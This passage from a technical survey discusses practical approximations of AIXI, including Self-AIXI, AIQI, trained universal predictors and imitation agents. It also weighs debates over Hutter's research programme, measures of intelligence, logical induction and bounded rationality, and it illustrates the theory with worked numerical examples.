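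The agent did not play optimally, except perhaps with the weak vaccine. With the strong vaccine, it kept vaccinating people who had already had two doses, although a third had no effect. A wasted round for a fifth of the population reduces the reward by about 113 units. The agent could not learn to stop because none of the predicates recorded who had already had two doses. It also began with considerable help, since the predicates could use the network's structure and the general form of the disease model.

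The prediction guarantee still holds for rewards, provided that the predicates remaining after selection can describe the true environment. If selection removes a predicate that the agent needs, further experience cannot restore it.

### Adding models while the agent runs

*Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter, 2023) addresses this problem by letting a human expert supply new models during the agent's lifetime. The difficulty is deciding how much weight to give a model with no track record.

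Suppose that models A and B start with equal weights of 1. A gives each of the next ten rewards a probability of 0.8, and B gives each a probability of 0.2. By Bayes' rule, their weights fall to about 0.107 and 0.0000001. The expert then replaces B with a better model, C. If C inherits B's weight, it starts with about a millionth of A's weight, and the agent will ignore it for a long time.

The new agent, DynamicHedgeAIXI, instead treats C as if it had predicted the past as well as the whole mixture did. The mixture gave the ten rewards a joint probability of about 0.054, so C starts with that weight, which is a third of the new total. After that, C gains or loses weight according to its own predictions. Each model can be a mixture of trees, like the one in Φ-AIXI-CTW.

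To choose an action, the agent calculates the value of every action under each model and averages these values by the models' weights. The values under each model assume that later actions will also be chosen using that model. Because the agent does not plan with the whole mixture, as AIXI does, it sees no benefit in an action whose only use is to reveal which model is right.

The value guarantee no longer requires a true model in the mixture from the start. It compares the agent with any sequence of the supplied models that switches to a new model only when that model arrives. If the sequence switches $k$ times, the horizon is $H$, the largest reward is $r_{\max}$ and the agent has seen $N$ models in total, the sum of squared differences between the two values is at most

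$$4kH^3 r_{\max}^2 \log N$$

For ten switches, a horizon of 4, rewards of at most 1 and 100 models, the bound is about 11,800. Over 100,000 cycles, that averages 0.12 per cycle, so a typical difference is about 0.34. The theorem assumes that the compared sequence of models generates the history, so it guarantees nothing about environments that none of the supplied models describes well. It also bounds errors in estimated value, not lost reward.

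Yang-Zhao and colleagues tested the agent on rock-paper-scissors, a small taxi-driving task and the same epidemic network. A program, rather than a human expert, replaced the lowest-weighted model every 4,000 steps with one built from a mixture of useful and useless predicates. The share of useful predicates rose by 5 percentage points each time. On the taxi and epidemic tasks, the agent did much better than U-Tree and PARSS-DT, and learned faster than a version in which new models inherited the old weights. In rock-paper-scissors, where two predicates are enough, it was less stable than U-Tree but eventually played optimally.

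Since the supply of knowledge improved on a fixed schedule, the experiments show that the agent can use better models when they arrive, but not that an expert could provide them. Yang-Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method puts "a huge burden of learning" on the expert, and suggest generating predicates semi-automatically. *A Model-Free Universal AI* predicts future reward directly instead of modelling the environment, an approach that belongs with the learned predictors in the next section.

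## Approximating AIXI by training or extending a predictor

MC-AIXI-CTW and its successors learn a model of the environment but plan again in every cycle. They discard most of the results of each search when the next percept arrives, even if a similar situation will come up again. A predictor can replace some of this search. An agent that can predict its own later actions, or the reward that will follow an action, can compare actions without searching for the best plan.

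### Predicting one's own actions

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, took this idea to its limit with an agent called Self-AIXI. Like AIXI, it has a mixture $\xi$ over environments. It also has a mixture $\zeta$ over policies, which serves as a model of itself. Policies gain weight by having predicted the agent's past actions. The value of an action $a$ after history $h$ is

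$$Q_\xi^\zeta(h,a) = \sum_{\pi} \omega(\pi \mid h) \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h)\, Q_\nu^\pi(h,a)$$

where $\omega$ and $w$ are the current weights of policies and environments. The last term is the expected discounted reward in environment $\nu$ if the agent takes $a$ now and policy $\pi$ chooses every later action. Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest value. AIXI instead assumes that all its later actions will be the best ones, so it has to work out what they are.

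Each choice improves on the agent's predicted behaviour by changing one action. The self-model then learns to predict the improved behaviour, and the next choice improves on that. If the self-model is accurate and changing a single action would not raise the value in any situation, then a longer plan would not raise it either.

Catt and colleagues prove that for every environment $\mu$ in the class,

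$$\mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi_S}\bigl[V_\xi^*(h) - V_\xi^{\pi_S}(h)\bigr] \to 0$$

where $\pi_S$ is Self-AIXI's policy and $V_\xi^*$ is AIXI's value under the same mixture. The policy class must contain $\pi_S$ itself, which is a grain of truth condition. The agent must also be "sensible off-policy". Roughly, its shortfall relative to AIXI after an unusual action must not be much larger than after its usual actions.

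The second condition links one-step improvements to whole plans. If the best single change of action would gain less than $\beta$ on average, and unusual actions increase the shortfall by a factor of at most $1+\alpha$, then the total shortfall is less than $\beta/(1-\gamma(1+\alpha))$. For $\gamma = 0.9$, $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.001$, this bound is about 0.018.

A small example shows what can happen without the condition. In each round, an agent can collect a reward of 0.3 or walk to a box. At the box, it can open the lid for a reward of 1 or wait and get nothing. Its self-model contains two policies, A with weight 0.2 and B with weight 0.8. Both always collect the 0.3, but if the agent were at the box, A would open it and B would wait.

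Self-AIXI values walking to the box at 0.2, so it collects the 0.3 instead. Both policies predicted this choice, so their weights never change. At the box, Self-AIXI would open the lid, so A is its own policy and the self-model has a grain of truth. Self-AIXI still earns 0.3 per round forever, while AIXI would earn 1.

Catt and colleagues conjecture that the condition holds for Self-AIXI except in exotic classes like this one. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, removed the need for the condition by making the agent act at random with a small probability $\tau$ in each cycle. In the example, the agent then sometimes reaches the box by accident and sees itself open it, which corrects the self-model. However, the agent comes only within some $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, because it never stops making random moves.

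Without random moves, Self-AIXI converges to AIXI's value, so it inherits AIXI's dependence on the prior. If a dogmatic prior makes AIXI do nothing, Self-AIXI with the same $\xi$ will learn to value doing nothing too. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that Self-AIXI also models itself separately from its environment, so it doesn't treat itself as part of the world.

Self-AIXI doesn't need to find the best plan, but calculating $Q_\xi^\zeta$ exactly still requires averaging over every possible future. Catt and colleagues tested an approximation that used context tree weighting to predict and Monte Carlo tree search to estimate values. It did better than a pure planning agent in three environments and equally well in two others.

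### Predicting returns

Kim and Lee's own agent, AIQI, has no model of the environment at all. It learns to predict its return, which is the discounted reward over the next $H$ cycles:

$$R_{t,H} = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^k\, r_{t+k}$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ keeps the return between 0 and 1. AIQI then rounds it down to a multiple of $1/M$:

$$z_t = \frac{\lfloor M R_{t,H} \rfloor}{M}$$

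With $M = 4$, the possible values are 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. A return of 0.62 gives $4 \times 0.62 = 2.48$, which rounds down to 2, so $z = 2/4 = 0.5$. The rounding error is always less than $1/M$. Predicting the rounded return is like predicting the next symbol of a sequence, so a Bayesian mixture of predictors can do it.

For each action, AIQI multiplies every possible return $z$ by its predicted probability and adds the results. Suppose it predicts that action L leads to returns of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. L is worth $0.05 + 0.2 + 0.225 = 0.475$. If R leads to 0 or 0.75 with equal probability, it is worth 0.375, so AIQI takes L, except that with probability $\tau$ it picks an action at random.

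The agent learns the return of an action only $H$ cycles later, so AIQI writes returns into its history only once every $N$ cycles, with $N$ at least $H$, and uses $N$ predictors in rotation. With $H = 3$ and $N = 4$, the predictor for cycle 20 receives the returns from cycles 4, 8, 12 and 16. The return from cycle 16 depends on the rewards in cycles 16 to 18, which the agent has already received.

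Kim and Lee prove that AIQI is strongly asymptotically $\varepsilon$-optimal, which means that with probability 1 the gap between its value and the best possible value eventually stays below any number greater than $\varepsilon$. AIXI cannot achieve this in all computable environments for $\varepsilon$ below 1/4, because it is deterministic. If several AIQI agents interact and the assumptions hold for each, they converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium.

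The theorem requires the following settings, where $H$ must be long enough that later rewards contribute at most $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/10$ to the return:

$$\tau \leq \frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}{10}, \qquad M \geq \frac{10}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}, \qquad N \geq H + \log_\gamma \frac{\varepsilon}{5}$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent needs at least 1,000 return levels, a horizon of 66 cycles and 104 separate predictors, and it may explore in at most one cycle in a thousand. After 10,000 cycles, each predictor has received fewer than a hundred returns, so experience is likely to be the scarcest resource.

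AIQI also needs a grain of truth, meaning that its class of predictors must contain the true distribution of returns under AIQI's own policy. That policy depends on the predictors. A reflective oracle can satisfy this condition, but no computer can implement one.

Like the other asymptotically optimal agents, AIQI has no protection against irreversible mistakes. Learning from someone else's behaviour can also mislead it. In an example modelled on one of Kim and Lee's proofs, pressing button 1 at every step of a round earns a reward of 1 at the end. Starting with button 1 and then pressing another earns 0, and starting with any other button earns 0.3. Suppose AIQI watches a player who keeps pressing button 1 to the end in only 15% of the rounds that begin with it. Before discounting, AIQI values starting with button 1 at 0.15 and starting with another button at 0.3, so it starts with another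 button. AIXI can learn the rule behind the rewards from the same data and press button 1 throughout.

Kim and Lee tested a version with context tree weighting on biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid. This version earned more reward than MC-AIXI-CTW for the same computing time because it doesn't simulate futures. However, Kim and Lee kept MC-AIXI-CTW's budget small, cutting it to 40 simulations per action on the grid to keep the running time manageable. They acknowledge that MC-AIXI-CTW can play optimally with far more computation.

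Their optimality theorem doesn't explain these results. They used only 9 return levels in two of the games. With so few levels, the theorem's condition on $M$ holds only for $\varepsilon$ above 1.1, which guarantees nothing because the largest possible gap is 1.

### Why log loss leads to a Bayesian mixture

Context tree weighting computes an exact mixture, but only over a narrow class of models. A neural network might learn to imitate a much broader mixture from examples.

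Such a network is usually trained to minimize log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the symbol that came next. The loss is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and 2 bits for 1/4. If a symbol follows a context with frequency $q$, the average loss is lowest when the network gives that symbol a probability of $q$.

Suppose the training data consist of 1,000 sequences of coin flips. Half come from coin A, which lands heads 90% of the time, and half from coin B, which lands heads 10% of the time. About 500 sequences begin with heads, 450 from A and 50 from B. Of these, about $405 + 5 = 410$ continue with a second head. After one head, the prediction with the lowest loss is therefore a probability of $410/500 = 0.82$ that the next flip is also heads.

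Bayes' rule gives the same number. After one head, the probability of coin A is 0.9, so the probability of another head is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. Nobody tells the network that there are two coins or which one produced a sequence. It only has to match the frequencies in the data, which already contain the Bayesian average. In general, the best prediction is

$$\pi(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_{\tau} p(\tau \mid x_{<t})\, p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, \tau)$$

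where $\tau$ now stands for a source of data and $p(\tau \mid x_{<t})$ is its probability given the symbols so far.

This holds at the minimum of the loss, which a real network may not reach. The network may be too small to represent the best predictions, or training may fail to find them. Log loss also weights each context by its frequency in the data. A context that never occurs adds nothing to the loss, so training doesn't constrain the network's prediction there.

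### Training on random programs

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, used programs instead of coins to generate the training sequences. To approximate Solomonoff's predictor, a network needs training sequences drawn from his prior. No program can compute this prior's exact predictions, but sampling from it is easy in principle. One feeds uniformly random bits to a universal machine and records its output. A particular 20-bit program then has probability $2^{-20}$ of being run, which is its weight in the prior.

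Some programs run forever, so a practical sampler has to limit program length, running time and output length. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that the frequencies in the samples converge to a limited version of the prior as the number of samples grows, and to the full prior if the limits grow as well. A network that always found the lowest log loss on such data would therefore converge to the version of Solomonoff's predictor whose probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

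Programs generated by coin flips are rarely interesting. Grau-Moya and colleagues used a small programming language called BrainPhoque, in which sampling programs from a different distribution yielded 137 times as many interesting ones. They prove that such a change preserves universality if the distribution is computable, gives every finite string a positive probability, and gives strings probabilities that approach 0 as their length grows.

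The proof shows that the new distribution is equivalent to the one produced by feeding coin flips to another universal machine. Changing the machine does a predictor little harm but can make an agent perform very badly, as the results on dogmatic priors show.

The experiments are far from the conditions of the convergence proof.

| Resource | In the proof | In the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Data | unlimited samples, from ever longer and slower programs | a finite sample from limited programs |
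| Parameters | enough to represent the prior's predictions | three sizes of each network |
| Context | grows without limit | 256 symbols |
| Optimisation | always finds the best predictor | gradient-based training, repeated from three random starts |

Grau-Moya and colleagues call their assumptions about capacity and optimisation unrealistic. They leave the effects of limited data and a network's inductive biases to experiment.

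Grau-Moya and colleagues compared several architectures, including LSTMs and Transformers. An LSTM reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory of fixed size, whereas a Transformer can refer back to every symbol in its context. One dataset came from randomly drawn suffix trees, for which context tree weighting gives the exact Bayesian prediction. They tested the networks on 6,000 sequences of 256 symbols, from trees up to 24 levels deep. Larger networks performed better in every architecture, and the largest LSTM and Transformer matched the exact predictor.

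This is the clearest evidence that training can produce a Bayesian mixture, because the correct answer is known. Networks trained on data from random programs can't be checked this way, because nobody can compute Solomonoff's predictions. Grau-Moya and colleagues found that larger networks did better on this data, and that large Transformers trained on it also did well on other kinds of sequence. This suggests the Transformers had learned reusable patterns, but it doesn't measure how close they came to Solomonoff's predictions.

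When Grau-Moya and colleagues extended the suffix-tree sequences to 1,024 symbols, the LSTMs continued to predict well. Transformers were often the best architecture at the training length and the worst beyond it, according to *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024). The paper suggests that this may be because the Transformers received a code for each symbol's position and had not been trained on the codes for positions above 256. A code for the distance between symbols might have helped. Solomonoff's predictor doesn't have this weakness, because its error bound covers the entire infinite sequence. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) is about the robustness of learned universal predictors.

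This training also resembles the search for a bounded-optimal program. The architecture corresponds to the machine, the distribution over programs to the designer's set of environments, and low log loss to the utility. If training found the best parameters, the network would be the bounded-optimal predictor among networks of that architecture, even if it was far from Solomonoff's predictor. Nobody has shown that training finds these parameters, except where an exact answer is available for comparison.

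### Acting by continuing a pattern

A trained predictor still needs a rule for choosing actions. *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) proposes an agent that needs neither a planner nor a reward. Each of its hypotheses is a program that generates complete histories of actions and observations. The agent mixes all such programs, giving shorter ones more weight, and samples its next action from the mixture's prediction.

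Joint AIXI also predicts its own actions, but it counts them as evidence. Ortega's agent updates its weights only on observations:

$$w(p \mid h) \propto w(p) \prod_{k} \nu_p(o_k \mid \text{earlier history}, a_k)$$

where $\nu_p$ is the distribution over histories that program $p$ generates.

Suppose that two programs make the same predictions about observations, but one takes action L with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. They start with equal weights, and the agent happens to choose L. If the agent counted this choice as evidence, the first program's weight would rise to 0.9, and the probability of L in the next cycle would rise from 0.5 to 0.82. A chance choice would gradually become a habit. Under Ortega's rule, the weights stay equal because the agent does not count its own actions as evidence.

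The agent therefore has to learn how to act from actions it observes. In Ortega's model, the agent and the world add symbols to a single stream. The world might supply "3 → 6, 5 → 10, 8 →", and a random draw then determines whether the world or the agent fills the gap. If the world fills it, the agent sees the answer and can learn from it. If the agent fills it, the target is the answer the world would have given.

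Ortega proves a bound on how far the agent's answers differ from these targets. Let $D_t$ be the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the target distribution and the agent's own, which measures the extra log loss from using the wrong one. Then

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}[D_t] \leq r \cdot \bigl(-\ln w(\mu)\bigr)$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the program that describes the world. The factor $r$ is an upper limit on the odds that the agent, rather than the world, has to fill a gap. If each gap has one correct answer, the same expression limits the expected number of wrong answers.

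For a world with a 100-bit program, $-\ln 2^{-100}$ is about 69. If a fair coin determines who answers, the agent makes at most about 69 mistakes on average over its entire existence. If demonstrations are scarcer and the world answers only one gap in ten, $r$ is 9 and the bound rises to about 624.

The proof starts from the fact that the mixture's total excess log loss on everything the world writes, including the answers it reveals, is at most $-\ln w(\mu)$. Because the draw is random, the gaps left to the agent resemble those the world fills, so good predictions on the world's gaps carry over to the agent's. The bound also holds if new questions keep appearing forever, so the agent cannot satisfy it just by memorising answers.

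The guarantee can fail if the draw depends on the answer, as when a teacher demonstrates only the easy cases. It can also fail if the agent can predict when it will have to answer. Two programs might then predict every demonstration identically but act differently when the agent has to answer, and no observation would distinguish them.

Ortega states that the result guarantees neither optimal reward nor safety. The agent can learn to maximise reward if the world supplies examples of optimal decisions, but something has to produce those examples. Cohen and colleagues' Mentee also depends on the quality of what it observes, but it may do better than its mentor, whereas Ortega's agent converges to its source. Ortega thinks this account fits large language models unusually well. The next section discusses the related claim that training these models approximates AIXI.

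### Limits of any computable predictor

Ortega's agent uses the full universal mixture, which no program can compute. If a trained network replaces the mixture, the guarantee no longer holds in at least some worlds. As with the speed priors, a program can run a copy of any network and always print the bit to which the network assigns the lower probability. Solomonoff's predictor would eventually learn this sequence, but the network never does.

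According to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg concluded that no computable approximation can have any of the optimality properties of Solomonoff's method. This conclusion applies to each computable predictor separately, so it doesn't rule out a series of ever larger predictors converging to the ideal, as Grau-Moya and colleagues' proof describes. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* adds that an ideal learner would also have to infer the distribution its training programs come from, and this inference is incomputable too.

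A more modest goal is to predict every sequence that has a program of at most $n$ bits. Ortega cites Legg's result that some computable predictors achieve this, but each needs a description whose length is at least proportional to $n$. This requirement alone is easy for a neural network to meet, since a million 16-bit parameters amount to 16 million bits, while even $n = 100$ would be ambitious.

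Data are likely to run out much sooner. Under coin-flip sampling, a particular 60-bit program appears about once in $10^{18}$ samples. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that effective computing power, which includes gains from better algorithms and greater investment, grows about tenfold per year. If all that growth went into drawing more samples, the length of program that a training set could be expected to include would increase by only about 3.3 bits per year.

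A network might not need to see every program, because it could learn parts that many programs share and combine them in new ways. The Transformers' success on sequences from other sources is some evidence for this, but no theorem shows how far this generalisation extends.

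## Whether approximating AIXI can organise research on general intelligence

Training a network on random programs starts from an ideal and works down to something a computer can run. Most AI research instead takes an algorithm that already handles some task and extends it to others. In 2012, Hutter argued that practical intelligent systems might appear where the two approaches meet, and he proposed AIXI as the ideal starting point for the first.

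### Hutter's top-down programme

Hutter blamed much of AI's slow progress on the lack of a definition of intelligence. The field's founders had built on deductive logic. When logic failed to provide a foundation for general intelligence, researchers turned to practical algorithms of limited scope, and most stopped discussing what intelligence was. He compared this to mathematics after Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in early set theory. Mathematicians recovered by agreeing on formal axioms, and Hutter thought AI needed a similar agreement.

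He proposed starting with one complete definition and deriving workable approximations from it, as designers of game-playing programs had done with minimax search. Minimax defines perfect play by following every line to the end of the game and assuming the best reply at each turn. Chess programs approximate this by searching only a limited number of moves ahead.

A shared target would also let researchers treat unrelated methods as approximations of the same thing. MC-AIXI-CTW, for example, uses context trees in place of programs and samples possible futures instead of searching them all. Hutter compared AIXI's role to that of string theory, which some physicists hope will unify their more limited theories. Critics could use the same comparison, because string theory has produced few predictions that experiments can test. Nearly any learning algorithm approximates AIXI in some sense, so researchers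 can't decide which one to build on that basis alone.

Hutter wrote that it would be "sensational" if a single algorithm learned hundreds of arcade games from the 1980s by trial and error, and he thought a variant of MC-AIXI-CTW could do it. Three years later, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind reported that one algorithm, DQN, had learned 49 Atari games from the screen image and the score, training separately on each game. Hutter had picked a good goal, but DQN reached it by a different method. It combines Q-learning with a neural network, and it has no mixture of environments and no planning. Legg and Veness co-wrote the DQN paper, so work on AIXI may have influenced the choice of goal even though it did not supply the method.

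### Pretraining as a bounded approximation

Genewein and colleagues make the current case for organising research around approximations of AIXI. AIXI consists of a predictor and a planner, and work on agents such as Self-AIXI suggests that the predictor can do most of what the planner does. A large network trained to minimise log loss can approximate a Bayesian mixture, in principle even the universal one. Language model developers already minimise log loss on internet text, which covers a very wide range of tasks. Genewein and colleagues suggest that this first stage of training, called pretraining, can be seen as a resource-bounded approximation of universal compression that improves with scale.

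Better prediction allows better compression because a program can store a symbol with predicted probability $p$ in about $-\log_2 p$ bits. A predictor that gives every correct character a probability of 1/4 compresses a million characters to about 250,000 bytes, and raising that probability to 1/2 reduces the size to about 125,000 bytes.

To follow AIXI's design, developers would next add explicit planning, including search while the model is in use. Genewein and colleagues leave open how far current agent software does this, and how far further training with rewards teaches models to plan implicitly. They also list things today's models do poorly, such as continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning. They conclude that the present approach might go a long way without meeting a fundamental theoretical obstacle, but call the arguments for this "neither complete nor conclusive".

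Researchers linked text compression to intelligence before large language models existed. In 2006, Hutter launched a contest to compress part of Wikipedia, reasoning that the best possible compressor would have to understand the text. But Genewein and colleagues concede that Universal AI theory has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI. Researchers also had other reasons to predict text. Claude Shannon was estimating the predictability of English by 1951. The match between pretraining and AIXI was therefore largely identified after the fact. It would be stronger evidence for the programme if researchers had used the theory to single out pretraining in advance.

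Genewein and colleagues compare AIXI to thermodynamics, which does not immediately show how to build a modern combustion engine. But thermodynamics does give engineers a target for efficiency. An engine that takes in heat at 600 kelvin and releases it at 300 kelvin can turn at most half of that heat into work, and engineers can measure how close a real engine comes to that limit. Solomonoff's error bound is the nearest equivalent for prediction, but it depends on Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute. No comparable bound covers agents that act.

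### Starting from a design that ignores time

Russell and Subramanian distrusted the approach of defining an ideal first and speeding it up later. John McCarthy had wanted researchers to establish what a program could do in principle before they worried about its speed. Russell and Subramanian thought this was probably right in the early days, but questioned whether the field would have taken this course if it had known how many problems are intractable. They believed, though they described this as unproven, that simple designs that ignore time may be poor starting points for finding the best program on a real machine.

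In their deadline example, a designer who ignored time would choose procedure C for its quality. Small improvements to C would not lead the designer to procedure B, which does better when the deadline is random.

Chess gives both sides some support. Alpha-beta pruning skips lines of play that cannot affect the result, and it provably finds a move as good as full minimax search does. With 35 legal moves in each position, a search eight moves deep covers about 2.3 trillion final positions. Alpha-beta pruning needs only about 3 million of them if it considers the best moves first. Researchers derived this saving directly from the minimax ideal. However, a program that stops after eight moves also has to estimate how good each final position is, and the definition of minimax provides no method for doing so.

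Much of a chess program's strength comes from that estimate. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge more generally that giving brute-force search more computation fails in virtually every domain beyond toy problems, and that progress has come from better priors, heuristics and learned estimates of value. On this evidence, a top-down definition can supply a system's overall structure and some safe shortcuts, but it leaves open most of the choices that determine how well the system performs on a real computer.

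### Convergence and affordable budgets

Many results about AIXI's approximations state that a method approaches the optimum as its computation or experience grows. Such a result does not say which of two methods is better at a budget that someone can afford. Suppose that a universal method may use $B$ steps for each decision and then has the value

$$1 - \frac{10}{\log_2 B}$$

while a simple heuristic has a value of 0.9 at every budget.

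| Steps per decision | Universal method | Heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| $2^{20}$ | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| $2^{40}$ | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| $2^{60}$ | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| $2^{80}$ | 0.875 | 0.90 |
| $2^{100}$ | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| $2^{200}$ | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The universal method converges to a perfect score and the heuristic never improves, but the universal method outscores the heuristic only after more than $2^{100}$ steps, which would take about 40,000 years on a computer that executes $10^{18}$ steps per second. With a day for each decision on that computer, the universal method would score 0.87.

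A defender of the programme can reply that computing budgets grow. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power grows tenfold each year. At that rate, a budget of one day's computation would reach $2^{100}$ steps in about seven years, and researchers who had relied on today's rankings would have chosen the wrong method.

The reply depends on the constant in the formula. If it is 20 instead of 10, the methods draw level at $2^{200}$ steps, and the wait rises from 7 years to about 37. A proof of convergence holds in both cases. The heuristic's designers would also be improving it during the wait.

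A theorem can guide a choice between methods only if it states how fast a method improves. The bounds for speed priors do this, although the running times they guarantee are far too long for any real computer. Asymptotic bounded optimality has a similar weakness, because it allows the program a faster machine without limiting how much faster. Russell and Subramanian wrote that they would be satisfied with such a program unless the speed factor were enormous.

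### Measuring progress towards the target

Researchers also need to know whether this year's systems are closer to the target than last year's. Nobody can compute a system's Legg-Hutter score, but a tester can estimate it by drawing environment programs at random, running the system in each for a limited time and averaging the rewards. By 2012, Hutter could cite practical tests, based on this measure, that ranked simple systems consistently.

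The time limit makes the estimate uncertain. Suppose an agent averages 0.40, counting a reward of 0 for the 30% of programs that have produced nothing when time runs out. Its true average across all the programs could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.70, because no general method can tell which of the unfinished programs are merely slow. If a rival averages 0.45 on the same test, the tester cannot be sure the rival is better.

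Testing an agent in randomly drawn environments also gives little information about how it performs in complicated ones. An environment whose shortest program has 1,000 bits contributes at most $2^{-1000}$ to the score, so an agent could go from useless to perfect in it without measurably changing the total. General abilities would help in many such environments at once, but the test would almost never draw one.

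Genewein and colleagues say they use the score to give a formal meaning to the idea of succeeding at ever wider sets of tasks, and don't use it literally. They expect that a specialised algorithm may beat AIXI on a narrow benchmark. As the benchmark broadens towards all computable tasks, AIXI must eventually win, provided both have learned from the same data.

They also consider the objection that an average over all computable worlds is the wrong measure for systems that have to work in this one. One reply is to count only tasks that interest humans now or will in the future, but a strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. Milder changes are to choose a reference machine that favours realistic environments, or to train a predictor on as much data as possible from interesting sources. The results on dogmatic priors show how much can depend on this choice, so whoever selects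 the machine or the data largely determines which systems count as intelligent.

### Goertzel's measure

Ben Goertzel, a researcher on artificial general intelligence, proposed in 2010 to build realistic environments and costs into the score itself. His measure replaces the universal weights with the probabilities of the environments and goals that an agent is likely to face. A second version also divides performance by the computation used to achieve it. In simplified form, the score is

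$$\sum_{\mu,\,g} \nu(\mu)\,\gamma(g,\mu)\,\frac{V^{\pi}_{\mu,g}}{Q}$$

where $\nu(\mu)$ is the weight of environment $\mu$, $\gamma(g,\mu)$ is the weight of goal $g$ in that environment, $V^{\pi}_{\mu,g}$ is how well policy $\pi$ achieves the goal, and $Q$ is the computation it uses.

This measure is easier to apply to a real system than the Legg-Hutter score, as long as someone supplies the weights. But dividing by computation can rank a weak agent above a strong one. An agent that achieves 0.9 with 100 units of computation scores 0.009, while one that achieves 0.1 with a single unit scores 0.1. A hospital that has 100 units available would still want the first agent. Bounded optimality avoids this problem because it fixes the machine and compares only performance, so a program does not score higher for leaving the processor idle.

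Goertzel's change is compatible with much of Hutter's programme, since a designer could still define an ideal agent for the new weights and try to approximate it. But the designer could no longer claim that one agent is the target for everybody.

### Wang's definition of intelligence

Pei Wang objects to the target itself. He defines intelligence as a system's ability to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system has limited memory and speed, and must accept new tasks at any time, including ones its designer did not foresee.

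AIXI meets half of this definition, because it lacks knowledge of its environment but has unlimited computation. For Wang, removing the limit on computation removes much of the need for intelligence. Such an agent, like Achille and Soatto's "savant", never has to decide which problems to work on or which memories to discard.

A defender of Hutter's view can answer that a definition of success need not include a method for achieving it. Bounded optimality can use the same value function as AIXI and restrict only which programs are allowed. This answer preserves AIXI's standard for judging behaviour, but it does not show that AIXI's mixture and exhaustive search are a good model for the internal design of a machine with limited resources, which is the part of the programme that Wang's argument casts the most doubt on.

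Wang's definition has led to a working reasoning program called NARS. It gives each belief a frequency, which is the share of the evidence that supports it, and a confidence, which rises with the amount of evidence. Given nine white swans and one black one, NARS would assign "swans are white" a frequency of 0.9 and, in its usual setting, a confidence of $10/11$, or about 0.91. It also gives each belief and task a priority, spends more time on those with high priority, and discards those with the lowest priority when memory fills up. Wang has not proved that NARS outperforms other programs on the same machine.

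### Logical induction

Other theories begin with a reasoner that has not had time to work everything out. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this kind of ignorance. If arithmetic implies that the 87,653rd digit of $\pi$ is a 7, then a perfect Bayesian, and likewise AIXI, must be as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2, without doing the calculation.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a standard for reasoners who lack this certainty. It treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays \$1 if the statement is true, so a probability of 0.3 means the reasoner will buy or sell the share for 30 cents. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

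Suppose the reasoner prices "the $n$th digit of $\pi$ is a 7" at 30 cents for one digit after another. If 10% of the digits are sevens, a trader who sells one share each time makes an average of 20 cents per share, and the profits grow without limit. A logical inductor therefore must lower its price to about 10 cents, unless it finds a quick way to predict the digits.

The standard comes with an algorithm that each day adds traders from a list of all efficient ones, gives each a limited budget and combines their orders. It then searches for prices at which the combined orders could earn at most a tiny amount. Such prices exist because each trader's orders must change continuously with prices, so a trader who buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

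Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, in the limit, the resulting probabilities become logically consistent and perform at least as well as Solomonoff's prior. The reasoner learns many patterns among mathematical statements long before it can prove the individual cases. Unlike AIXI, it can run on a computer.

But Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the program is impractical. It uses its resources inefficiently, and it doesn't choose actions or even which questions to think about. They also prove that no program can calculate how long a logical inductor will take to become confident of the statements it can prove. Suppose a program could give, for any statement and any level of confidence, a date after which the price would stay above that level if the statement were provable. We could then search for a proof of a statement while also checking, for every level, whether the price was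 ever below that level after its date. If the statement has no proof, its price eventually stays below some level short of \$1, so one of the two searches always succeeds. This procedure would decide which statements are provable, and logicians have shown that no procedure can do that.

According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), the theory of logical induction also lacks upper bounds on what a limited reasoner can do and useful estimates of how much computation such a reasoner needs for particular tasks. Although logical induction solves a problem that AIXI leaves out, its guarantees are therefore no more useful than AIXI's for choosing between programs that must run with a realistic amount of computation.

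### Bounded inductive rationality

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer extend this approach from beliefs to decisions. In each round, the agent chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent has to satisfy two conditions:

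- **No overestimation.** In the long run, the agent's estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing its recommendations, and may go on rejecting it only if the rewards fall further and further short of the promises in total.

Together, these conditions ensure that the agent does well. Suppose one option always gives a reward of 0.6. A hypothesis that recommends this option and predicts a reward of 0.6 is always correct, so the agent can reject it only finitely many times. After that, the agent's estimate must be at least 0.6, and by the first condition, so must its average reward.

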